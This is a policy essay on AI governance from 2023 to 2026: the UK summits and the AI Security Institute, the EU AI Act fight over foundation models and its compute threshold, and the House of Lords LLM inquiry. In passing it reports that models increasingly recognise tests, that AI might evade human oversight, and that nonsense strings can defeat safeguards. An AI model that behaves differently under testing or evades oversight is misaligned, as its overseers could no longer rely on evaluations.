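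The government defended the summit's scope by saying, correctly, that other international forums were already working on other risks and that the programme included election disruption, bias and crime. The official guest list also included the Ada Lovelace Institute and several other organisations known for work on present harms, so the open letter's complaint applies more to workers than to researchers. But the government did not divide its own effort among risks as the international forums did. It had built a well-funded team for frontier models and nothing comparable for recruitment software.

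People worried about present harms and people worried about extinction had often treated each other as rivals, but Tegmark, who attended, thought they were beginning to want the same things. The roundtable summaries partly support this view. Participants in the session on national policy wanted governments to address both existing and emerging risks with proportionate rules, and several groups asked for outside testing of models. Bristow and colleagues had found a similar overlap in the policies that researchers on both sides supported. Such agreement is easy to reach when nobody has to choose which concern to fund, though, and the public opinion experiments described earlier provide little evidence about how ministers spend their time.

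Officials had already answered the objection about adoption in the discussion paper, where they wrote that the greatest risk of all was a loss of trust in AI, because it would permanently deny people the benefits. By this reasoning, a safety test makes a hospital more willing to buy a model. The argument is plausible, but neither the government nor the Center for Data Innovation had measured whether talk of extreme risk made organisations more or less likely to use AI.

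The accusation about companies is the hardest to judge. LeCun and Ng feared that large developers would get a licence that shut out competitors, but the developers got a voluntary system in which they chose what to show the government. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared that industry would secure weak rules, which fits Britain better than the fear of a cartel. However, Sunak had his own reasons to avoid a law, including his wish to attract AI businesses, so weak rules do not prove that companies wrote them. A House of Lords committee, which was already taking evidence on language models, later judged the government's change of emphasis.

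### From safety to security

The voluntary system started slowly. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that most of the leading companies had not yet given the institute access to models before release. By the end of that year the institute had worked with its American counterpart to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In May 2024, at the second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, though each company set its own limits.

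France, the next host, called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave far more time to investment, jobs and the public interest. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration, and the British government complained that the declaration did not address national security enough. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 emphasised development and sharing AI's benefits more widely.

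A few days after the Paris meeting, Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on loss of control. The country's main centre for testing AI now excluded bias, one of the best-documented present harms, so the narrow scope that the Ada Lovelace Institute had criticised in 2023 had become official policy. The change is also the strongest evidence against Tegmark's hope that the two agendas would merge.

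The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has lasted better than the summits' shared focus. Bengio's team published an interim version before the Seoul meeting, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that existing systems lack the abilities needed for a loss of control but are improving in relevant ones, such as working for long periods without help. Models have also become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good test results less reassuring. The report finds that experts still disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Officials described the same dispute in 2023, but the examples are now much less hypothetical.

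### A frontier law that has not arrived

Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Pressure for a bill rose that autumn after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction and reports emerged that AI agents had attacked government websites in Australia, Canada and the United States.

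Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told his party's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, an AI lawyer, replied that Narayan was overstating his case. A developer who trains on unlicensed books may have to pay the copyright holders, but has probably not committed a crime.

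A ban on training in Britain would also do little about models trained elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom.

On 12 October, Narayan (2026) sounded readier to act, promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". He said that laws to protect children in mills had achieved little until the state employed factory inspectors to enforce them in 1833. At first there were four inspectors for thousands of mills. He compared them to the AI Security Institute, which employs more than a hundred technical experts. The history supports his case for expertise, but it also counts against relying on expertise alone, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, whereas the institute's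 scientists see an unreleased model only if the company agrees.

On the same day, the government said it would consider using an existing cyber security bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out plans to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight, and to have near misses reported as well as serious accidents. That would be the closest thing in British law to a rule on loss of control, but it would mainly bind the organisations that run essential services and would affect the companies that build the models much less.

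Members of Parliament wanted the government to do more. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The government has no legal right to examine a model or power to halt its release, and developers are not required to report incidents. Whistleblowers and people seeking compensation for harm caused by AI have too little protection. The committee praised the institute but noted that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Its proposed remedies included a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. It acknowledged that American and Chinese companies make most of the advanced models and are outside British jurisdiction.

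Two days later the government responded to a different committee, on human rights, which had asked for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to the risk. Ministers stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). So Britain still regulates most uses of AI by the method set out in the 2023 white paper, despite a change of government and three years of rapid progress in AI.

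The language about control has changed much more. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told senior members of Parliament that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which systems could improve themselves without human direction. He wanted nations to agree that people must always remain in control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes his proposed Manchester Compact, an agreement among the G20 group of large economies:

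- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of criminals.

Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that the heads of the AI Security Institute had warned Burnham in a letter that nobody yet knows how to make sure a model always behaves as its developers want. They also said there was no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would work on more capable systems. The 2023 discussion paper had also described unintended goals as an unsolved problem. But in 2023 officials placed the danger in a hypothetical future, while the institute was now describing companies that already used AI to do much of their research.

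Burnham hopes to conclude the compact in November 2027. He acknowledged that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner, but he wanted international principles before a British AI bill. The government has set no date for the bill.

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, explained the reluctance more bluntly in a BBC interview. He said that domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed compulsory independent tests before release, days after the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for such tests to become normal. He feared losing access to the newest models if Britain acted alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Officials also worried that the institute might lose its valuable early access to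 American systems if Britain created a new regulator. The institute had recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain. The two men disagree about bargaining power, which depends on how much the companies want British customers and how much British organisations need the models. A company might well delay a release to avoid one country's tests, particularly if the market is small. But having no law does not guarantee access either. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, even though Britain had no frontier AI law.

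## The European dispute over regulating foundation models

The European Union had been writing an AI law for two years when British ministers decided in 2023 not to legislate. The European Commission, which drafts the Union's legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by how people would use them. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, put strict duties on high-risk ones, such as hiring, and place few or no requirements on the rest.

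A foundation model fits badly into this scheme because it has no single use. The same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and its developer may never know how it is used. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Council of the European Union, where member states' governments negotiate, changed its position under successive presidencies. A draft from the Slovenian presidency left general-purpose AI outside the law until someone put it to a regulated use. The Council added some duties under the French presidency for general-purpose AI that might be used in a high-risk system, and proposed the full set of duties under the Czech presidency. France later led the opposition to such rules.

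In June 2023 the European Parliament went further, adding an article that imposed duties on every developer of a foundation model, regardless of how people used the model.

### The executives' letter

On 30 June, more than 150 business leaders asked the European Union to reconsider its proposed rules (Fortune, 2023). Their *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, also addressed to the other two institutions, was signed by the heads of Siemens, Renault and Deutsche Telekom. Yann LeCun of Meta and the three founders of Mistral AI, a French developer founded that year, also signed.

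They argued that developers would face compliance costs and liability out of proportion to the risk. They said innovative companies would then move abroad, investors would take their money out of European foundation models, and Europe would fall behind America in productivity. They also thought that AI assistants would replace search engines and shape culture, so a region without strong models of its own would lose cultural influence as well as income.

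The executives accepted that AI needed rules. They wanted a duty of care in developing models, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before new models were introduced, and they said these requirements "must be enforced". But they thought the law should state only broad principles, which a body of experts would put into practice and revise as the technology changed.

The executives argued for proportionate regulation, but they gave no estimate of the costs and no example of an investor who had pulled out. They also did not discuss a drawback of their alternative. If a law contains only principles, a company can't know what it must do until the experts decide, and investors dislike that uncertainty as well as expense.

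### November 2023

Parliament, the Council and the Commission had to agree on a final text, and they seemed close on 24 October, when Parliament accepted two tiers of rules for foundation models instead of equal rules for all. On 5 November Spain, which then chaired the Council, circulated a draft that would require every developer to document what its model could and could not do, and to show that it had respected copyright. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the law taking effect, while Parliament wanted the definition in the law itself.

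The talks broke down on 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's technical committee on telecommunications. France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules on foundation models. According to Taylor Wessing, Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and rejected "un-tested norms", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document that explains how a model works, what it can do and where it fails. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no penalties at first. According to Euractiv's *France,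 Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), penalties could follow only after systematic breaches of the codes and a study of what had gone wrong.

An unnamed parliamentary official told Euractiv that the proposal was "a declaration of war". Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, rejected it in a post quoted by Meyer (2023) in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. Voss said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, which Parliament was already asking for.

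The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It kept the two tiers but softened the duties, and it replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Both sides had reason to settle, because European Parliament elections were due in June 2024 and a delay might have stopped the law from passing.

### Does the risk lie in the model or in its use?

The three governments wrote that the risks of AI lay in its applications rather than in the technology itself. IBM and Andrew Ng were making the same argument in Washington, but it was stronger in Europe because the AI Act would already regulate high-risk uses. Meyer interpreted the joint paper as a proposal that would have kept the ChatGPT app covered by the Act but exempted GPT-4, the model underneath it. The companies called the extra tier for powerful models a "regulation within regulation".

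Their other argument was economic. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha were far behind the American leaders in computing power, funding, data and staff, and feared that new duties would slow them down just as they were beginning to catch up. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, argued that Europe could compete with the world's best in AI only if it regulated uses of the technology rather than the models themselves, according to Inquirer Technology.

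The second tier, however, would have applied mainly to the leading developers, most of which were not European. It would have mattered little to a company that stayed small, but Mistral and Aleph Alpha planned to grow. Like the medium-sized company in the licensing example, they might have faced the extra costs just as they were catching up.

Critics replied that the joint paper put the burden on the wrong companies. For example, a twelve-person firm that builds software for ranking job applicants on somebody else's model would have to answer for unfair rankings under the AI Act. It could test the results and add filters, but if the model had learned to mark down foreign surnames, the firm couldn't retrain it and probably couldn't see the data that caused the fault. A model card might disclose the problem but wouldn't fix it. Jascha Bareis argued in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*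 (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the three governments were shifting all the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller businesses and public agencies. "All" is too strong, since developers would still have had to write the model cards. But if a thousand firms each spent €50,000 looking for the same fault, they would spend €50 million in total and still be unable to fix it in the model, whereas the developer could find and fix it once.

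Bareis also asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it. He thought the proposal was a set of lofty principles with no outside check. That is a little unfair, because the governments did suggest a body that could check the cards and left room for penalties later. But a company could have ignored the code for years before there were enough breaches to bring in penalties, and the first companies to break it would have had the least reason to expect one.

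The proposal also raised questions about whose interests it served. Germany's government championed Aleph Alpha, whose backers included SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until 2022, co-founded Mistral and led its lobbying, according to Meyer. O had also signed the executives' letter, which lists him by his former office and does not mention his role at Mistral. Max Tegmark, whose institute had organised the pause letter, publicly objected that former ministers should not lobby on subjects they had overseen.

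Bareis cites a figure of more than €97 million a year for the technology industry's lobbying of EU institutions. The figure dates from 2021 and covers lobbying on every subject, so it is weak evidence about this dispute. He also counts Mistral and Aleph Alpha as "BigTech" alongside Meta and Alphabet, though the two companies complained that they were small. The case for regulatory capture is stronger at the national level, where two governments adopted the position of companies they were promoting. Publishers and artists lobbied on the other side, for rules on foundation models, because they hoped to learn whose work the developers had used.

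On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that a weakened or failed AI Act would be seen as a "historic failure".

### The December compromise

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that kept binding duties in two tiers. It included the codes that France, Germany and Italy had wanted, but as a way of complying with a law enforceable by fines.

All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also give firms that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, which partly answers the complaint about smaller firms. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are excused from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

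Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

For a typical language model, engineers estimate that number with a simple formula:

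C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly 5% of the threshold. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^25, so it falls under the stricter rules.

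The threshold spares small developers because reaching it is expensive. Performing 10^25 operations takes about 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for a year at their rated speed. Assuming the chips run at 40% of that speed and rent for $2 an hour each, the computation costs about $44 million. A university laboratory or a new company adapting an existing model will rarely spend that much, so it can ignore the second tier without legal advice.

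But a model's danger depends on what it can do, and the computation used to train it is an imperfect measure of that. Heim and Koessler estimate that later improvements can be worth five times the training computation. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, could then perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25, three times the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, giving it some of the larger model's skill with less computation. The danger also depends on the training data. A small model trained on the genes of viruses might be more useful to a terrorist than a much larger one trained on film reviews.

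Like President Biden's threshold, the European one will also catch more companies as computation gets cheaper, unless somebody raises it.

The law allows for some of this. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can place a model that falls below the threshold in the stricter group, using evidence such as test results and the number of users, and it can change the threshold. This makes computation a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler recommended. The law is weakest on dangerous models trained with less computation than the threshold, because their developers have no duty to report the computation they used and officials have to find the models themselves.

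### How the law has fared

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, though the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. To help developers comply, independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

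Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed too. A later list, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. The company must still obey the law and show by other means that it does.

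The two companies whose fears had helped delay the AI Act voluntarily signed the code within weeks of its publication. This suggests they found its terms acceptable, though signing was also the easiest way to deal with duties they could no longer avoid. Signing gave them less legal protection than they might have liked. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only official European standards create a presumption that a developer is complying, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

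In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The final regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postponed the rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 for many systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The bodies writing those standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Omnibus also banned AI tools that undress people in photographs, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

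Industry called the wider drive to cut digital rules too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

The rules on models went ahead on schedule, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address several named risks, including loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests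 for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

France, Germany and Italy had wanted binding law for uses of AI and light rules at first for models. By the autumn of 2026 the European Union was enforcing its duties for models, while most of its duties for high-risk uses were still at least a year away. Regulating uses has been slow partly because there are so many of them and each set of requirements needs its own standard. Models are easier to supervise because they come from a few dozen developers.

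### Did the money leave?

Mistral is the clearest counterexample to the executives' prediction that investors would abandon European foundation models. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral described this in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* as the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Talks had begun by June, at nearly double its valuation of the previous September (Dina (2026), *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation*). Samsung led the round, and BlackRock, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz took part. These foreign investors had plenty of alternatives, and they invested a month after the Commission gained the power to fine Mistral.

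Aleph Alpha has fared less well. In November 2023 Taylor Wessing cited its recent funding commitment of $500 million as evidence that European companies were gaining ground. Yet *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) puts its total venture funding at about $126 million. The commitment may have included grants or orders, which would explain the difference. Aleph Alpha now makes small language models for businesses and government agencies. In September 2026 it signed an agreement to merge with Cohere, a larger Canadian developer. If regulators approve, the combined company will use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Berlin and Toronto. The German retailer Schwarz Group, which already backed Aleph Alpha, is investing billions in Cohere, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026).

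Moving to Toronto gives a company little protection from the AI Act, though an opponent of the Act could describe this move as the flight abroad that the executives had predicted, with German capital following. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still applies to anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever they are based. Small language models are also unlikely to reach 10^25 operations, so the heaviest duties probably had no direct effect on Aleph Alpha, which would have found competing with OpenAI expensive under any law.

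These two histories can refute the claim that duties for models would make large investments in Europe impossible. They can't show how much investment the Act discouraged, or whether it discouraged any. Investors poured money into AI everywhere in these years, and Mistral might have raised more without the Act. Mistral's accounts also don't include companies that founders never started, or started in California. If European developers' funding had grown from €1 billion to €4 billion while American funding grew sixfold, Europe would have raised €2 billion less than if it had kept pace. Even then, a researcher would have to separate the law's effect from those of more expensive electricity, scarcer chips and a more divided market.

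Some of Mistral's money also came from investors with political reasons to help. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the 2026 round (Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*), and Luxembourg and the French state bank Bpifrance also took part. Mistral sells itself on sovereignty, meaning customers keep control of their data and do not depend on a single supplier. Demand for sovereignty could attract investors whatever the AI Act required.

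Both sides of the 2023 dispute can cite Mistral's success. Supporters of binding rules can point out that investors stayed after the rules came in. Supporters of the joint paper can reply that investors stayed because lobbying had already softened the rules and because no fines could be imposed until August 2026. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how Mistral would have done under the duties Parliament voted for in June 2023, which never became law.

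## The House of Lords inquiry and its case for proportionate regulation

In July 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, began an inquiry into the technology behind ChatGPT. According to the inquiry's official page, *Large language models*, members wanted to know what had to happen over the next one to three years for Britain to respond to the opportunities and risks. The committee, chaired by the Conservative Baroness Stowell, heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. It questioned Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit, and published its report on 2 February 2024.

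The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) describes a "Goldilocks problem" of regulating a technology neither too early nor too late. Britain regulated cars too early with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of a motor car waving a red flag. It acted too late on seat belts, which were invented in 1885 but did not become compulsory for British drivers to wear until 1983. Both mistakes are obvious now because everyone knows how dangerous cars are. With AI, the committee had to start with a forecast because nobody knew how dangerous the technology was.

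### How much harm, and how soon

The committee borrowed its scale of harm from the government's National Risk Register, which ranks emergencies by deaths, injuries and cost.

| Level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

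The committee identified cyberattacks, terrorism, artificial images of child sexual abuse, and disinformation as the most immediate security risks, and expected them to be minor to moderate over the next three years. In each case it thought language models would mainly make existing crimes easier and cheaper. Lyric Jain, who runs a company that counters disinformation, estimated that Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000.

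The label "moderate" sounds milder than the harms it covers. Terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales in the eighteen years to March 2021, about five a year, so an attack at the bottom of the moderate range would kill as many people as terrorists did in eight average years. The scale also measures some harms poorly because it counts only deaths and financial cost. A disputed election might kill nobody and cost little, and neither measure captures the suffering of an abused child.

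The committee described three plausible routes to catastrophe: a chemical or biological release, much more destructive hacking tools, and the failure of a model connected to something like the electricity grid. It judged a catastrophe unlikely within three years but would not rule one out. It was almost certain that no existential disaster would happen within three years, and thought it "highly likely" that none would happen within ten.

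The committee attached no percentages to these phrases. Reading "highly likely" as 90% would leave a one-in-ten chance of an existential disaster by early 2034, twice the median estimate that researchers gave AI Impacts for the next hundred years. The committee can't have meant this, because it also called the risk a "remote chance", and its summary dismissed wider concerns about existential risk as "exaggerated". The summary was more dismissive than the chapter on risk, where members conceded that the likelihood was above zero and that experts still disagreed.

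### Four witnesses

Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI developer Cohere, did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Stuart Russell, the textbook author who had signed both of the year's open statements, partly agreed. He told the committee that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence, though they were "a piece of the puzzle". They could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, an ability he thought a machine would need to overcome human resistance. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than twenty years to fix this.

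Blunsom was talking about the models themselves, and Russell about what people might build with them, so both could be right. Blunsom's answer was more relevant to an inquiry into language models over the next three years. The ten-year forecast depends more on Russell's answer, and the committee was more confident than he was.

Blunsom did worry about disinformation and the security of elections, and he wanted heavy regulation wherever a model's answer could affect the course of someone's life. Russell also complained that developers of language models could not show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure was, as developers of nuclear power stations have to. He said that users could defeat a model's safeguards by putting a string of nonsense in front of a harmful question. In his view, companies were trying to add safety to systems they had already built, which did not work, and should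 have been designing safe ones from the beginning. In response, the committee asked the AI Safety Institute to find ways of encouraging such designs.

Ian Hogarth and Wendy Hall disagreed about what the government should do first. Hogarth, who led its Frontier AI Taskforce, thought the government should deal with the threats to national security before it could "really start to think about the opportunities". He expected developers to use up to a million times more computation within a decade, producing "breath-taking capabilities". That would be slower growth than in the previous ten years, when the computation used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million.

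Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, accepted that safety mattered but thought ministers had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". She said the government was neglecting its earlier plans for skills, industry's adoption of AI and people whose work AI disrupted. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, replied that the work was still balanced and that only the public rhetoric had changed.

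The committee sided with Hall and concluded that the government had shifted too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". McLean has the better case on spending. The AI Safety Institute received £100 million for two years, while in 2023 ministers announced £1.4 billion for powerful computers that researchers and businesses could use. The comparison is rough, because some of those computers were for other kinds of science and would take years to build. Ministers' speeches and their closure of advisory bodies support Hall's criticism much better than their budget does.

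### Does safety need a strong industry?

The Communications and Digital Committee argued that a country can't lead on AI safety for long without successful AI companies and universities. Many people instead treat safety and commercial success as competing priorities for ministers.

People learn to make AI safe partly by building it. Moez Draief, who managed Mozilla.ai, told the committee that the skills gained from working on commercial models are often the ones safety work needs most. A government will also struggle to recruit skilled people if the best entrepreneurs and academics have left for better offers abroad. Other countries also listen to those who know the technology. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that if Britain failed to become a centre for developing and using AI, it would probably lose influence over international standards.

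The first step is largely right, but it does not require British companies to build the models. In the government's reply to the committee that April, the technology secretary, Donelan (2024), reported that the AI Safety Institute had hired 30 technical experts and that its team had a combined 168 years of experience with frontier AI. Some members had gained theirs at leading AI companies. Britain had thus assembled a respected team without having a company to match OpenAI. Draief himself spoke of "building or testing" models, and the institute tests models that others have built.

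A strong industry attracts engineers to London, but it also competes with the government for them and can usually pay more. The committee recommended secondments from industry, and McLean wanted better pay for technical public servants. Universities were another weakness. The number of funded doctoral places in AI had fallen, and David Barber of University College London called the situation "alarming".

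The third step is the weakest. Britain persuaded 28 countries to sign the Bletchley Declaration largely by inviting them and preparing well. The European Union wrote rules for American developers because those developers want European customers, and the committee listed that customer base as one source of the Union's strength. The Glenlead Centre argued in written evidence that Britain would lose influence if it failed to legislate, because businesses would follow other countries' stricter rules.

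The committee came close to a better reason for wanting developers at home, which is that a government has power over companies that build their models in its country. Companies have to build them somewhere, because they need energy, computers and customers. British ministers hesitated in 2026 to impose tests on American developers because they feared losing early access to the models. They would have had less to fear from a company with its laboratories in Britain. But a government proud of its developers may not want to restrain them. France and Germany each had a promising developer in 2023, and they led the opposition to binding European rules on models.

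A strong industry can make safety work easier, but it can also make safety rules harder to pass. The argument for a strong industry is a good reason to train more researchers and give them computers. It does not show that ministers would improve safety more by spending the next £10 million on start-ups than on tests.

### Proportionate did not mean light

The committee called for "proportionate" regulation, as opponents of AI regulation often do, but it also wanted compulsory government tests of "high-risk high-impact" models. It asked for the government to have clear powers to enforce safety recommendations, suspend a model's release and order its recall. Websites hosting a dangerous model would have to take it down.

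At Bletchley, ministers had relied on companies' promises to cooperate. The committee welcomed those promises but thought it "naïve" to believe they would be enough in the long term. Just before the committee finished taking evidence, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days, which showed that the people who make a promise can suddenly lose their jobs. Camrose admitted that Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese companies. It was also unclear whether any law would let officials stop a company that released a dangerous model against the government's advice.

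The proposal had two gaps. The committee called for compulsory tests just after McLean had told it that AI did not yet have an equivalent of even the first stage of a medical trial. Members knew this and asked the AI Safety Institute to develop the tests, but a government can't sensibly fail a model until somebody has agreed a pass mark. The committee also advised against "extensive primary legislation" aimed solely at language models, because the technology was too new, but a power to order a recall would almost certainly need an Act of Parliament. A short Act covering a few models might have satisfied both recommendations, but the committee did not propose one.

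Choosing which models to test was also difficult. The committee considered size, computation, cost and capability, and found that none of them perfectly indicated how dangerous a model was. It thought capability probably mattered most but was the hardest to measure, so it recommended a combination of criteria that officials could revise.

The committee's other proposals were less dramatic but would have affected more people. It wanted accredited standards for AI, with private auditors checking companies against them much as accountants check their books. Government departments would then buy only from suppliers who met the standards. It also wanted the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to work out who is liable when a model causes harm. A manager at BT had complained that her company might be held responsible for faults in a model without knowing what data the developer had used.

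The committee also wrote to ten regulators to find out whether they could do the work the 2023 white paper had given them. Ofcom, which regulates communications, had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which deals with discrimination, had no data scientists or AI governance specialists. The central team meant to support all the regulators had 23 staff, and in November 2023, eight months after the white paper, regulators still did not know how it would work. The committee wanted the main regulators to have standard powers to demand information and audit AI systems, backed by serious penalties. These proposals address present harms, since a law against biased hiring is of little use if the regulator can't examine the software.

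The committee took a middle position on open-weight models, which it called "open access". Some people could already train such a model in six hours for a few hundred dollars, and nobody could recall one after its release. Yet the committee thought a complete ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It wanted the AI Safety Institute to find ways to track these models and to review when publishing the weights was safe. Under its proposals, low-risk developers would be free to carry on, and the tests for dangerous models were not to keep small companies out.

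### What a small chance of a large loss is worth

The committee never calculated how much spending a given risk would justify. People who all want proportionate rules can still disagree about almost every one of them.

A catastrophe at the bottom of the committee's range would cost £10 billion. The expected loss is £100 million if the chance of it is 1% (0.01 × £10 billion), and £10 million if the chance is 0.1%. The AI Safety Institute's budget for its first two years was £100 million, which looks about right to someone who believes the chance is 1% and ten times too large to someone who believes it is 0.1%.

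Even the first person should hesitate, because spending money on a risk seldom removes all of it. If the £100 million cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents an expected loss of only £50 million. In general, spending C pays for itself when

r × p × L ≥ C,

where p is the chance of the disaster, L is the loss and r is the share of the risk that the spending removes. With a loss of £10 billion and spending of £100 million, the results are as follows.

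| Chance of the disaster | Expected loss | Share of the risk the spending must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £10 million | Impossible: removing all of it is not enough |
| 1% | £100 million | 100% |
| 5% | £500 million | 20% |
| 10% | £1 billion | 10% |

The chances in this table are well within the range of expert estimates. Experts also disagree about r. Russell thought existing safeguards did not work, which would make r close to zero for money spent on more of them.

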